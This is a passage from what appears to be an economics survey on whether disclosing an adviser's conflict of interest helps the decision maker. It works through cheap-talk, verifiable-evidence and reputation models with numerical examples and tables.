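The biases can also differ in size. Suppose the adviser's bias is either +0.3 or −0.1, with equal probability. Under disclosure, the adviser with a bias of +0.3 conveys no information, while the other says "low" below 0.7 and "high" above it. The decision maker's average loss is 0.0571. If the bias stays hidden, her average loss is 0.0462 in an equilibrium with two messages. The adviser with a bias of +0.3 then conveys some information by switching messages at 0.13. The adviser with a bias of −0.1 switches at 0.53, which splits the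 range almost evenly and is more informative than a split at 0.7. His loss falls from 0.0408 to 0.0234. Both types communicate more precisely in this example, which Li and Madarász raise as a possibility when the biases are in opposite directions.

### When only the size is uncertain

If every possible bias points the same way, no opposite distortion cancels it, and disclosure can help or hurt. Suppose the adviser is aligned with probability p = 0.1 and otherwise has a bias of 0.26. Under disclosure, an aligned adviser reveals the state exactly, but a bias of 0.26 is just large enough to prevent any communication, so the decision maker's expected loss is 0.9 × 0.0833 = 0.0750. If the bias stays hidden, her expected loss is only 0.0697 in an equilibrium with two messages.

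Because there is a small chance that the adviser is aligned, the decision maker trusts "high" slightly more than she would if she knew his bias was 0.26, so the biased adviser says "low" when the state is below 0.045. The aligned adviser would lose nothing under disclosure, but now loses 0.0420 because he has to use the same two vague messages. The biased adviser's loss falls from 0.1509 to 0.1342.

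With the stronger bias of 0.6 and p = 0.5, as in the previous section, the decision maker's loss is smaller under disclosure (0.0417) than in the finer of the hidden-bias equilibria worked out there (0.0572). An adviser with a bias of 0.6 says "buy" in every state, so he reveals nothing about the state even when his bias is hidden, and hiding it makes the aligned adviser's good news less believable. Hiding the bias can help only if it leads the more biased adviser to say different things in different states.

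Whether disclosure helps the decision maker also depends on how uncertain she is about the size of the bias. When the bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, her loss is 0.0721 under disclosure and 0.0753 when the bias is hidden and the adviser uses two ratings. Further ratings barely reduce the loss from hiding. Three quarters of these advisers are too biased to convey anything once she knows their bias, but she gains a lot from learning who the others are. When the bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.3, hiding does slightly better, with a loss of 0.0451 using only two ratings, compared with 0.0459 under disclosure.

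When the adviser's possible biases are close together, disclosing the actual bias hardly matters. In an example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the bias is 1/5 with probability 60% and 1/6 otherwise, and the decision maker's loss is about 0.056 whether or not she learns which it is.

Coarser information can reverse the result. In *On the bright side of correlation information transmission*, Battaggion and Karakoç (2022) study moderately and radically biased experts who don't see the state θ. Each expert instead receives a yes-or-no signal, which is "yes" with probability θ. Battaggion and Karakoç find that doubt about the biases makes moderate experts less willing to tell the truth.

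A version with only one expert shows why. The average state is 1/3 after a "no" and 2/3 after a "yes". If the decision maker believes him, lying about a "no" raises her action by 1/3. An expert with an upward bias of less than 1/6 doesn't want so large an increase, so he tells the truth. If half of all experts are radicals who always say "yes", she discounts a "yes" and chooses 0.56 instead of 2/3. Lying then raises her action by less, so only an expert with a bias below 1/9 still tells the truth. A moderate expert with a bias of 0.15 therefore tells the truth if she knows his bias and lies if she doesn't. Her loss is 0.0694 under disclosure and 0.0833 without it. In the uniform game, an adviser who is tempted to exaggerate can still be informative by using longer intervals, but an expert with a single yes-or-no signal can't make his message vaguer in this way.

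### What the result depends on

The tables above compare the best equilibrium under disclosure with particular equilibria under hiding, and the ranking can depend on which equilibria people play. At b = 0.04, hiding is much better than disclosure if the adviser can use many messages. If he and the client are used to two ratings when the bias is hidden, disclosure is better, because a known bias that small supports an equilibrium with four intervals. Babbling is also an equilibrium under both rules, and Chen, Kartik and Sobel's argument for selecting the equilibrium with the most messages applies to an adviser whose bias is known.

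The form of the loss function seems less important, at least for equal and opposite biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarize Li and Madarász as saying that the decision maker may prefer nondisclosure if her utility function is "concave enough", meaning roughly that large errors hurt her much more than small ones. In the example, nondisclosure is better for her even without much concavity. If both players care about the absolute size of the error instead of its square, the advisers still switch at 0.3 and 0.7 when b = 0.2. The decision maker's expected error is 0.165 when the bias is hidden, 0.205 when it is disclosed, and 0.25 without advice.

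The result depends heavily on how advisers respond to being discounted. Suppose they use linear exaggeration whatever the decision maker does, so that an adviser with a bias of 0.2 always reports θ + 0.2. Under disclosure, she subtracts 0.2 and learns the state exactly. If the bias is hidden, she can't tell θ + 0.2 from θ − 0.2 for most reports and loses 0.024, so disclosure is clearly better. Disclosure does harm in the equilibrium model only because an adviser who expects her to correct for his bias changes what he says. If instead the decision maker takes every report literally, she is wrong by 0.2 whether or not the bias is disclosed. The laboratory experiments discussed later test how people respond.

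The client must also be unable to find out the bias for herself. In the two-message equilibrium at b = 0.2, if she secretly learned which way her adviser leaned, she would know which of two intervals the state was in, and her loss would fall from 0.0392 to 0.0308, so she always has a reason to look. But if the adviser expects her to look, he behaves as he would under mandatory disclosure and her loss rises to 0.0608, so being able to investigate him may leave her worse off.

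Disclosure can also fail to help for reasons this game leaves out. Bourjade and Jullien (2011), in *The Roles of Reputation and Transparency on the Behavior of Biased Experts*, study an expert who also cares about his reputation, and find that revealing how strong his bias is doesn't always improve the information he gives.

### When the adviser doesn't know his own bias

So far the adviser has known his own bias. If b = 0.2 and he doesn't know the direction either, his expected bias is zero. With squared-error losses, he then wants the decision maker to choose θ, so he tells her the truth and she loses nothing. A firm that could hide from its advisers which products pay them more would do better than one that hid this only from its clients.

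Kishishita and Tsujita (2026), in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*, study a related problem inside a firm. An employee knows the circumstances of a project and advises a manager on how ambitious it should be. The right level also depends on the employee's potential, which neither knows. Both want a more ambitious project for an employee with high potential, but the employee gives potential more weight because the skills he gains will still be useful to him if he leaves. His bias is therefore proportional to how much potential he believes he has. The firm can assess his potential and decides in advance how much of the result to announce to the employee and the manager.

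Announcing the result lets the manager fit the project to the employee, but it also changes the employee's bias and therefore how much she can learn from him about the project. In one example, his bias is 0.067 if he knows his potential is low and 0.267 if he knows it is high. Suppose the probability of high potential is 40%. If the firm announces nothing, his expected bias is 0.147, and he can use two messages. The manager's loss is 0.0437, including 0.0014 because she doesn't know his potential. If the firm announces everything, an employee with low potential can use three messages, but one with high potential can convey nothing. The manager's average loss is then 0.0460, so the firm does better by announcing nothing, even though its interests are the same as hers.

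Kishishita and Tsujita prove that full disclosure is optimal when the conflict is small enough, because the employee still gives good advice, and when it is large enough, because he conveys nothing whatever the firm discloses. Between these extremes, the firm may do better by withholding some or all of the assessment. How common high potential is doesn't affect whether full disclosure is optimal, but it does affect which policy is best when full disclosure isn't. When high potential is rare, for example, the firm may do best with one rating that proves low potential and another that leaves it uncertain.

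These results assume that the manager and the employee always play the most informative equilibrium. They differ from the case for hiding a conflict of interest because the manager has a direct use for the assessment, which favours disclosing it, and because without disclosure neither the manager nor the employee learns it. A doctor usually knows who pays him, so a rule against disclosure can't make him as candid as an employee who has never seen his own assessment.

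### Whether advisers would reveal their bias themselves

If disclosure is not required, the decision maker can still ask the adviser about his bias, but his answer would be worthless if the two possible biases are equal and opposite. For example, if b = 0.2 and she believes whatever he says about his bias, an adviser who is biased upward loses 0.1008 by admitting it. If he claims to be biased downward, she responds to his messages by choosing 0.45 or 0.95, and he can get the higher action whenever the state is above 0.5. This reduces his loss to 0.0208. An adviser who is biased downward gains just as much by claiming to be biased upward.

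Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a short calculation to show that asking a lone adviser fails for any two biases of different sizes. Suppose the decision maker uses n intervals with an adviser who admits to the smaller bias, b₁, and m intervals with one who admits to the larger, b₂. Add what each type would gain by posing as the other. The total is

(b₂ − b₁)² × (2 − 1/n − 1/m),

which is positive unless both answers lead to babbling. At least one type therefore gains by lying, whatever intervals she offers. Letting her choose the number of intervals at random doesn't help.

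Competition between two advisers changes this. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' example, each adviser has a bias of 1/5 or 1/6. Both state their bias before either knows θ, and the decision maker then hires one. If they state the same bias, she hires one at random and uses the two-interval equilibrium for that bias. If they state different biases, she hires the one who states the smaller bias but ignores his advice. The adviser she doesn't hire loses 0.1233, the same as an adviser with a bias of 1/5 would lose if she hired him and ignored his advice.

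An adviser with a bias of 1/5 can therefore gain only if the answers match. If most advisers have that bias, admitting it gives him the best chance of a match. An adviser with a bias of 1/6 might also want to claim 1/5 to match. But if his rival also has a bias of 1/6, this claim loses him the job, and he would rather have the job even if the decision maker ignores him. Both types tell the truth if the probability that an adviser has the larger bias is between about 61% and 81%.

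Securing this honesty hurts the decision maker considerably. If that probability is 70%, she gets no useful advice 42% of the time, and her loss is 0.0692, compared with 0.0569 if she hired an adviser without asking about his bias. Her threat to ignore the winner is also hard to believe, because when the answers differ, she knows his exact bias, and both would be better off using the two-interval equilibrium. Babbling is an equilibrium at that point, but the usual practice of selecting the most informative equilibrium would rule it out and remove the incentive to be honest.

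Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their first construction is bad for the decision maker and offer another in which she never ignores the adviser. The biases are 0.072 and 0.2, and the larger one has a probability between 6.8% and 9.2%. When the answers differ, a public randomising device makes her hire the more biased adviser 65% of the time, which rewards him for admitting his bias. They conclude that she does better this way than in any equilibrium in which nobody states a bias.

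That conclusion doesn't seem to hold. When the larger bias has a probability of 8%, her loss is 0.0269 with truthful answers and 0.0281 with the biases hidden and two messages. But hiding the biases also allows an equilibrium with three messages, in which only advisers with the smaller bias ever send the lowest one, and her loss is then 0.0261. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' own condition for ruling out a third message requires the larger bias to have a probability above about 12%, which their example doesn't meet.

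## Models in which the adviser can withhold evidence but not fake it

In the models so far, the adviser could mostly say anything because the decision maker couldn't check it. Many advisers have less freedom. In *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, Ming Li and Ting Liu give the example of a homeowner choosing between leasing and buying solar panels. Her salesperson may earn more from one of the two, and he may know the terms of a subsidy that would settle her choice. He can keep quiet about the subsidy, but if he lies about it, she can find out and he may face a severe penalty.

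Economists use "verifiable evidence" to mean information that an adviser can withhold but can't falsify. In models with such evidence, the decision maker can learn something even when the adviser says nothing.

### Why silence is bad news

Suppose the decision maker knows that the adviser has a bias of 0.25 and that he has seen the state θ. He can prove what θ is or stay silent. If she treated silence as uninformative and chose 1/2, he would prove any state above 1/2 and stay silent about any state below it. The average state when he is silent would then be 1/4, so she should respond to silence by choosing 1/4. But then he would rather prove any state between 1/4 and 1/2, which lowers the average state when he is silent to 1/8. The same reasoning repeats until she responds to silence by choosing 0 and learns every state exactly, whereas under cheap talk an adviser with the same bias is useless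 to her.

Economists call this unravelling, and Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. It also happens with smaller biases, because an adviser with an upward bias stays silent only in states below the action that silence leads to. The decision maker therefore always has a reason to lower that action.

The unravelling argument requires the decision maker to be sure that the adviser has evidence. If he may have none, an adviser with unfavourable evidence can stay silent and pass for an uninformed one. Li and Liu credit Dye (1985) with showing that unravelling is then incomplete, in a model where the decision maker knows the adviser's bias.

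### An adviser who may have nothing to show

Li and Liu study an adviser who may be uninformed and whose bias is hidden. In the uniform version of their model, the bias is +b or −b, with b no larger than 1/4. The adviser knows θ with probability q, and can then prove it or stay silent. Otherwise he knows nothing and has to stay silent. The decision maker knows b and q, but not the direction of the adviser's bias or whether he has any evidence.

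Let y be the decision maker's action after silence. If the adviser proves that the state is θ, she chooses θ, which is b away from his ideal action. He therefore prefers silence only when y is less than b away from his ideal. An adviser with an upward bias, whose ideal is θ + b, withholds states between y − 2b and y. An adviser with a downward bias, whose ideal is θ − b, withholds states between y and y + 2b.

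If the two directions are equally likely, these intervals balance around the mean, and y is 1/2. With b = 0.1, the first adviser withholds states from 0.3 to 0.5, and the second withholds states from 0.5 to 0.7. The first adviser prefers to reveal a state of 0.25. He wants 0.35, and silence would lead to 0.5, which is 0.15 too high, while revealing the state leads to 0.25, which is 0.1 too low.

The adviser therefore withholds moderate evidence and reveals extreme evidence. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2018), in *A Model of Voluntary Managerial Disclosure*, find the same pattern among company managers whose preferences respond to the state about as strongly as investors' do. Managers whose preferences respond less strongly reveal moderate states and withhold extreme ones.

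The decision maker's expected loss when the bias is hidden is

(1 − q)/12 + 8qb³/3.

The first term is the cost of the adviser's ignorance, and the second is the cost of what he withholds.

### What disclosing the bias does to silence

Now suppose she learns that the bias is upward. An informed adviser who stays silent must have seen a state below y, and no downward-biased advisers remain to balance him. She therefore lowers her action after silence to

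y = 1/2 − 2qb²/(1 − q).

The withheld interval moves down with y, but its length is still 2b as long as y is at least 2b. When the state is uniform, disclosing a small bias therefore draws out no extra evidence. It also leads the decision maker to choose an action below 1/2 when the adviser knows nothing, although 1/2 would then be best. This adds 4q²b⁴/(1 − q) to her loss. If the bias is downward, her action is too high instead, and the added loss is the same.

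When b = 0.1, q = 0.2 and the bias is hidden, the decision maker's loss is 0.06720, of which 0.8/12 = 0.06667 comes from ignorance and 0.00053 from withheld evidence. If she learns that the bias is upward, she chooses 0.495 instead of 0.5 after silence, and her loss rises to 0.06722, an increase of only about 0.03%.

The same calculation with other values of q, keeping b at 0.1, gives:

| Probability of being informed, q | Action after silence, upward bias disclosed | Loss, bias hidden | Loss, bias disclosed |
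|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.495 | 0.0672 | 0.0672 |
| 0.50 | 0.480 | 0.0430 | 0.0432 |
| 0.90 | 0.320 | 0.0107 | 0.0140 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.0035 | 0.0028 |
| 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.0027 | 0.0000 |

Li and Liu conclude that disclosure hurts when the bias is small and the adviser is unlikely to be informed. Disclosure does hurt in that case, but the harm is negligible, because silence nearly always means that the adviser has no evidence, and the decision maker barely reacts to it. The harm is serious when the adviser usually has evidence. When the probability q that the adviser is informed is 0.9, disclosure raises the decision maker's loss by 30%. An upward-biased adviser who knows nothing then leaves her with an expected loss of 0.116, which is worse than having no adviser.

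Disclosing the adviser's bias starts to bring out more evidence once the withheld interval reaches the end of the range of states. With b = 0.2 and q = 0.9, an upward-biased adviser withholds states from 0.1 to 0.5 if his bias is hidden. If the decision maker knows his bias, she chooses 0.24 after silence, and he can withhold only states from 0 to 0.24. The extra evidence reduces her loss by 0.0150, while her overreaction to silence from an adviser who has no evidence adds 0.0067. Overall, her loss falls from 0.0275 to 0.0192.

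These two effects balance at a cutoff bias. Writing s for √(1 − q), Li and Liu show that disclosure hurts when

b³ < s²(3 + s) / (32(1 + s)³).

The cutoff is 0.243 when q is 0.2, 0.227 when q is 0.5, and 0.166 when q is 0.9. Since the model allows no bias above 0.25, disclosing the bias hurts over most of the range unless the adviser is very likely to be informed. If he is certain to be informed, silence can only mean that he is withholding evidence, so disclosing the bias leads him to reveal all of it and always helps.

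### How far the result extends

Disclosing the bias can hurt the decision maker even when she already knows its direction. Suppose she knows that the bias is upward but not whether it is 0.05 or 0.15, and let q be 0.8. Without disclosure, she chooses 0.40 after silence. With disclosure, she chooses 0.48 if the bias is 0.05 and 0.32 if it is 0.15. The average choice is the same, but because her loss is the squared error, the larger distortion raises it more than the smaller one lowers it. Her average loss from misreading innocent silence rises from 0.0020 to 0.0033, and the withheld intervals keep their lengths.

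Disclosing the adviser's bias does less harm when one direction of bias is more likely than the other, because the decision maker is already somewhat suspicious of silence before she learns the bias. At b = 0.1 and q = 0.9, disclosure adds 0.0032 to her loss if the two directions are equally likely and 0.0024 if the probability of an upward bias is 75%.

Whether disclosure helps also depends on how the state is distributed. With a uniform state, withholding an interval of length 2b causes the same loss wherever the interval lies. But if middle states are more common than extreme ones, an adviser with a hidden bias withholds exactly the states that occur most often. Disclosure moves the withheld interval to rarer states, a gain that is absent in the uniform case. Li and Liu show that this can make disclosure helpful even when the interval keeps its full length. For a triangular distribution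 that peaks at 1/2, with b = 0.1, disclosure starts to help when q is about 0.956, compared with 0.986 in the uniform case.

These results assume that the client draws the right conclusion from silence. Li and Liu cite evidence that clients often don't infer as much bad news from silence as they should, and suggest that this could strengthen the case against disclosure, because unravelling depends on suspicion. But it could also weaken the case, because a client who always chose 1/2 after silence would never overreact to it, so disclosing a bias to her would do neither good nor harm in the uniform model.

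The adviser has his own reason to dislike disclosure of his bias. With b = 0.1 and q = 0.9, an upward-biased adviser who knows nothing expects to lose 0.093 if his bias is hidden and 0.162 if the decision maker knows it. When he is informed, he loses the same amount either way. Li and Liu conclude that advisers will not volunteer their conflicts. Disclosure would hurt an uninformed adviser less if he could prove his ignorance, because she would no longer confuse him with one who was hiding evidence.

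### An adviser who always has evidence

Unravelling can fail when the decision maker is sure that the adviser is informed but does not know the direction of the bias. Wolinsky's *Information transmission when the sender's preferences are uncertain* (2003) is an early model that combines verifiable evidence with doubt about what the adviser wants. According to Li and Liu, it models this doubt differently than they do and does not examine whether disclosing the adviser's interests would make anyone better off.

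Mezzetti's *Manipulative Disclosure* (2025) studies an adviser who always knows the state and may be biased in either direction. In the working-paper version (Mezzetti 2020), the adviser can prove that the state lies in any interval that contains it, so he can reveal everything he knows, part of it, or nothing.

If the decision maker knows that the adviser's bias is upward, she can assume that the state is at the bottom of any interval he shows. He can then do no better than show an interval that starts at the true state, so she learns the state exactly. She doesn't need to know how large his bias is, because the same assumption works for every upward bias.

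This reading fails when the decision maker doesn't know the direction of the adviser's bias. Suppose he proves that the state is between 0.4 and 0.6. He may want her to choose 0.5 because he saw 0.4 and is biased upward, or because he saw 0.6 and is biased downward. If the two cases are equally likely, the opposite biases cancel, as they did under cheap talk, and she chooses exactly what he wants. Mezzetti calls this full manipulation and proves that some advisers achieve it in every equilibrium.

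How many advisers get their ideal action depends on how evenly upward and downward biases are balanced. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be any number between −0.3 and 0.3, and ignore the ends of the range of states. Every upward-biased adviser then has a downward-biased counterpart with the same ideal action, so every adviser gets his ideal action. The decision maker's loss is the average squared bias, 0.03.

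Now let the bias run from −0.3 to 0.5 instead. Upward-biased advisers outnumber downward-biased ones and no longer have enough counterparts to hide among. By Mezzetti's formula, an adviser gets his ideal action only if his bias is at most

0.5 − √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.1.

An adviser with a larger bias can push the decision maker's action only 0.1 above the state. Her loss falls to 0.0167, even though the advisers are more biased on average. Mezzetti therefore advises decision makers not to worry about a strong bias as long as they know its direction.

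Li and Madarász found that under cheap talk, this kind of pooling could leave the decision maker better off than disclosing the adviser's bias would. That can't happen here, because an adviser who always has evidence would reveal all of it if the decision maker knew which way he leaned.

### A seller who decides in advance what to show

The advisers above decide whether to show evidence after they have seen it. In *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2025), the adviser is a seller who, before seeing the evidence, commits to a rule for when he will show it. A firm is in roughly this position if it fixes the contents of its product sheets before it knows how each product will turn out. The buyer knows neither the value of the object nor how much the seller earns by selling it. The seller wants to sell as often as possible, but he also wants to steer sales from less profitable objects to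 more profitable ones.

In a simple example of steering, an object is worth 0.2 or 0.8 to the buyer and earns the seller 1 or 3 when sold, with all four combinations equally likely. The buyer buys with a probability equal to her estimate of the object's value. The seller earns 1 on average whether he always shows the value or never does.

The adviser earns more by disclosing selectively. He shows the value when a profitable object is good or an unprofitable one is bad, and stays silent in the other two cases. When he is silent, the buyer estimates the value at 0.5. A bad but profitable object then sells with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2, and a good but unprofitable one with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8. His average profit rises to 1.15. The buyer still learns the value half the time, because he can influence her only by showing some of the evidence.

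If a transparency rule reveals the adviser's profit on each object, silence about a profitable object no longer helps him as much, because buyers can tell it apart from the good but unprofitable objects he also kept silent about. He now cares only about how evidence affects total sales, which depends on the curvature of demand. He commits to showing nothing if good news wins fewer sales than bad news loses, and shows everything if it wins more. Onuchic shows more generally that this curvature determines whether transparency leads the adviser to disclose more or less evidence.

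The table gives three versions of the example, with v as the buyer's estimate of the value. The last two columns show how much more the seller earns by knowing the value.

| Probability of a sale | Evidence shown, profit hidden | Evidence shown, profit disclosed | Gain from knowing, hidden | Gain from knowing, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √v | Half the time | Never | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| v | Half the time | Seller indifferent | 0.15 | 0.00 |
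| v² | Half the time | Always | 0.24 | 0.18 |

These gains matter if the seller must pay to learn the value. An earlier version, *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021), includes costly information gathering, which transparency can discourage by removing the profit from steering. In the bottom row, transparency makes an informed seller show everything. But if investigating costs 0.20 and the buyer can see whether the seller has done it, he investigates only when his profit is hidden, so transparency leaves her with no evidence.

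This case against transparency depends on the seller's commitment to his rule. Once he has a good but unprofitable object, he would rather show its value and sell it with probability 0.8 than follow the rule and sell it with probability 0.5. In the 2021 version, a seller who can't commit fully discloses the value under transparency. The argument therefore applies better to a firm with a fixed and visible policy than to a salesperson who decides case by case.

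### Two ways for disclosure to backfire

The difference between cheap talk and evidence is clearest when both models have the same equal and opposite biases. At b = 0.2, the decision maker's losses are:

| What the adviser can do | Loss, bias hidden | Loss, bias disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Say anything, always informed | 0.0293 | 0.0608 |
| Show evidence or stay silent, always informed | 0.0213 | 0.0000 |
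| Show evidence or stay silent, informed half the time | 0.0523 | 0.0555 |

The cheap-talk row uses the best equilibrium under each rule. Disclosure does harm there by making an informed adviser's messages vaguer.

In Li and Liu's uniform model, by contrast, disclosing the adviser's bias never makes an informed adviser withhold more. The harm arises when the adviser has no evidence, because the decision maker partly attributes the adviser's silence to concealment, and this error is larger when she knows the direction of the bias.

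## Models in which the adviser guards a reputation

A client who sees the same adviser every year can compare last year's advice with what happened. If the advice turned out well, she trusts the adviser more, which gives him a reason to be accurate. But a dishonest adviser can exploit that trust, and an honest one may distort his advice to keep it.

Most models in this section use a simpler state θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The decision maker's best action y is the probability she gives to θ = 1. Without advice she chooses 1/2 and loses 1/4, compared with 1/12 in the earlier sections. The probability p that the adviser is aligned, which economists call his reputation, now changes over time.

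### An enemy who earns trust and then spends it

In Sobel's 1985 model, a friend always tells the truth, while an enemy wants the decision maker to be as wrong as possible. Both know θ, and she learns it after acting. If an enemy tells the truth with probability h, an accurate report raises the adviser's reputation from p to

p / (p + (1 − p)h).

A false report lowers it to zero, because only enemies lie.

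Suppose there are two decisions, the second 1.92 times as important as the first, and p starts at 0.6. On the last decision an enemy has no reason to protect his reputation, so he lies. If the decision maker believes he is honest with probability p, her squared error is p². If she already knows he is an enemy, she ignores him and her squared error is 0.25.

In equilibrium, the enemy tells the truth half the time on the first decision. The decision maker therefore expects an accurate report with probability 0.8, and chooses 0.8 or 0.2 depending on what he says. If he lies, he raises her squared error from 0.04 to 0.64, a gain of 0.6. If he tells the truth, his reputation rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which lets him cause a squared error of 0.5625 on the next decision, instead of the 0.25 he could cause after a lie. That difference of 0.3125, multiplied by 1.92, is also 0.6, so he is indifferent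 between lying and telling the truth.

The decision maker gains from the repetition on average. Her expected loss is 0.16 on the first decision and 0.20 on the second, compared with 0.24 on each if enemies always lied. But if the adviser is an enemy who has earned a reputation of 75%, she loses 0.5625 on the second decision, more than twice what she would lose with no adviser.

The enemy's behaviour depends on the relative stakes. At p = 0.6, he always lies the first time if the second decision matters less than about 0.27 times as much as the first, and never lies the first time if it matters more than about nine times as much. When he never lies the first time, the decision maker learns nothing about the adviser from an accurate first report, so a good record on small matters is weak evidence of how an adviser will behave on a large one.

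### False advice that passes for an honest mistake

In Sobel's model, an enemy can deceive the decision maker only once, because she knows that an honest adviser is never wrong. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (1992) extends the model to advisers whose private information is noisy. Their examples are corporate insiders and market gurus, who can move prices with distorted announcements.

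Let the adviser's signal match the state with probability γ. An honest adviser reports his signal. An opportunist reports it with probability h and otherwise reports the opposite, so he is right with probability r = hγ + (1 − h)(1 − γ). The adviser's reputation becomes

pγ / (pγ + (1 − p)r) after a correct report, and

p(1 − γ) / (p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)(1 − r)) after a wrong one.

With p = 0.6, γ = 0.75 and h = 0.5, a correct report raises the adviser's reputation to 69% and a wrong one lowers it to 43%. If he is wrong once and then right once, and the opportunist's behaviour is unchanged, his reputation ends at 53%. When the adviser knew the state exactly, the same honesty rate of one half gave a reputation of 75% after a correct report and zero after a wrong one.

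Noise also slows learning. After one report, an honest adviser's reputation averages 63% and an opportunist's 56%. With exact information, the averages would be 75% and 37.5%. Benabou and Laroque conclude that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out", and that regulators may need to restrict trading by insiders where truthfulness is hard to verify.

### Why an aligned adviser shades his advice

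Both of these models assume that the honest adviser tells the truth, but *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) lets the adviser choose whether to do so. Its example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If she says so, a policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her later advice. She may therefore recommend affirmative action against her judgement, even if she cares only about good policy.

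Morris's game has two periods, each with a new state. In each period the adviser sees a signal that matches the state with probability γ, where 1/2 < γ < 1, and says "0" or "1". The decision maker acts and then learns the state. An aligned adviser has the same losses as the decision maker in both periods. A biased adviser wants the highest possible action whatever the state.

In the second period nobody has a reputation to protect. In the informative equilibrium, an aligned adviser reports his signal and a biased one says "1". After "0" the decision maker knows that he is aligned and chooses 1 − γ. After "1" she chooses

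(1 − p + pγ) / (2 − p),

which rises with his reputation p. Both types therefore want to enter the second period with a good reputation, the biased adviser because it gets him higher actions and the aligned one because she will follow his good advice more closely.

Now take γ = 0.75 and an initial reputation of 0.5, and suppose a biased adviser cares equally about both periods. If an aligned adviser tells the truth in the first period, a biased one always says "1". His reputation then changes as follows:

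| First message | True state | Reputation afterwards | Her action if he says "1" next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0" | 0 or 1 | 100% | 0.750 |
| "1" | 1 | 43% | 0.568 |
| "1" | 0 | 20% | 0.528 |

An adviser who says "1" loses reputation even when he turns out to be right, because biased advisers say "1" more often than aligned ones. Morris proves that this happens in every informative equilibrium.

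If an aligned adviser sees a signal of 1 and reports it, the decision maker chooses 0.583. If he says "0" instead, she chooses 0.25, which raises their expected loss on this decision by 0.222. But his reputation then becomes 100% instead of 43% or 20%, which lowers their expected loss on the next decision by 0.0186. He therefore tells the truth unless the second decision matters more than about twelve times as much as the first.

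### How shading destroys the message

Above that ratio, shading his advice some of the time can strengthen the aligned adviser's incentive to shade. Suppose he says "0" half the time after seeing a signal of 1. The decision maker then learns less from "0" and responds with 0.417 instead of 0.25. If biased advisers still always say "1", the aligned adviser's loss on the current decision from a false "0" falls to 0.071, and his gain from a better reputation rises to 0.0235.

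The biased adviser would not keep saying "1" either, because switching to "0" after a signal of 0 would lose him 0.133 in the current action and gain him 0.229 in the next one. Once he also says "0", the message no longer proves that its sender is aligned. In this example, no informative equilibrium exists when the second decision matters more than about twelve times as much as the first. Both types then babble, and the aligned adviser gets neither a better decision nor a better reputation. Morris proves more generally that the first message conveys nothing if the second period matters enough to the aligned adviser.

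The lost information concerns the less important decision, which limits the damage. In the example, the decision maker loses 0.25 on the first decision instead of 0.229. She would do better if a different person, with no record of the first meeting, made the second decision.

When the aligned adviser does tell the truth, learning about him helps her. Morris separates two benefits. She can weigh his second message better, which in the example lowers her second-period loss from 0.229 to 0.225. A biased adviser may also restrain himself. If he cares ten times as much about the second period as the first, he says "1" after only 29% of signals of 0, and her first-period loss falls to 0.203. An aligned adviser then has less reason to misreport, because saying "0" distinguishes him less clearly from a biased one. He tells the truth until the second decision matters about 48 times as much as the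 first.

### When the distortion disappears

Morris's result requires a biased adviser who leans in a known direction. If he were an enemy, as in Sobel's model, he would have no favourite message for an aligned adviser to avoid, and an equilibrium with a truthful aligned adviser would always exist. With two possible signals, such an equilibrium also always exists if biased advisers are equally likely to lean either way. With more signals, Morris expects advisers' messages to cluster towards the middle.

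The adviser's information must also be noisy and impossible to check. If the adviser knew the state exactly and cared enough about the future, there would be an equilibrium in which every adviser told the truth, because the decision maker could treat any wrong report as proof of bias. The same would hold if the adviser could later prove what signal he had seen. Morris also rules out paying the adviser for accuracy.

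A concern for reputation can even lead unbiased experts to deliberately take the politically incorrect stance in some circumstances, as Chen and Ishida (2015) find in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*. The next section covers a laboratory experiment that tests whether unbiased experts tend to avoid the message a biased expert would send.

Wang (2009), in *Reputation acquisition of underwriter analysts*, studies analysts who know a firm's exact value, which can be any number. In this model, an aligned analyst never marks down a good stock. A biased analyst is honest about most stocks and lies only about sufficiently bad ones, where he has the most to gain. When he lies, he gives the stock the highest rating because he will lose his reputation anyway. Wang therefore predicts that the recommendations of biased and unbiased analysts differ only in the top category, whereas Morgan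 and Stocken's one-period model predicts differences in every category.

### When advisers choose how much to learn

In Morris's model, both types of adviser are equally well informed, so an aligned adviser can show that he is aligned only by avoiding the message the biased adviser favours. In *Analyst Reputation, Communication, and Information Acquisition*, Meng (2015) replies that real analysts decide how much research to do. If aligned analysts do more research, they are right more often, so accuracy becomes evidence of alignment.

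For example, suppose that aligned analysts are right 90% of the time and biased ones 80%, that the two types are equally common, and that both report truthfully in the first period. An analyst's reputation then rises from 50% to 53% if he is right and falls to 33% if he is wrong, whether he said "0" or "1". An aligned analyst now has no reason to shade his report, since reporting truthfully helps both the current decision and his reputation.

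Keeping the biased analyst honest is harder. When he sees a signal of 0, he can get a much higher action by saying "1", and a truthful report improves his expected reputation only slightly. With Meng's payoffs, he tells the truth in this example only if he puts more than about 23 times as much weight on the second period as on the first.

Meng also shows why aligned analysts would choose to learn more, even though a biased analyst gains more from a good reputation. In the second period a biased analyst says "1" whatever he knows, so research helps him only by improving his reputation before then. At most, a better reputation moves the investor's action from 1/2 to γ, where γ is now the aligned analyst's accuracy. An aligned analyst uses his research to choose between "0" and "1", and that choice moves the investor's action from 1 − γ to at least 1/2. This change is at least as large as the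 one the biased analyst can get, so better information is worth more to the aligned analyst.

If both types care enough about the future, then in the most informative equilibrium both do research, the aligned type does more, and both report truthfully in the first period. Morris found babbling in this situation. If they care little about the future, only the aligned type does extra research. He reports truthfully, while the biased type always says "1", and an adviser again improves his reputation by saying "0".

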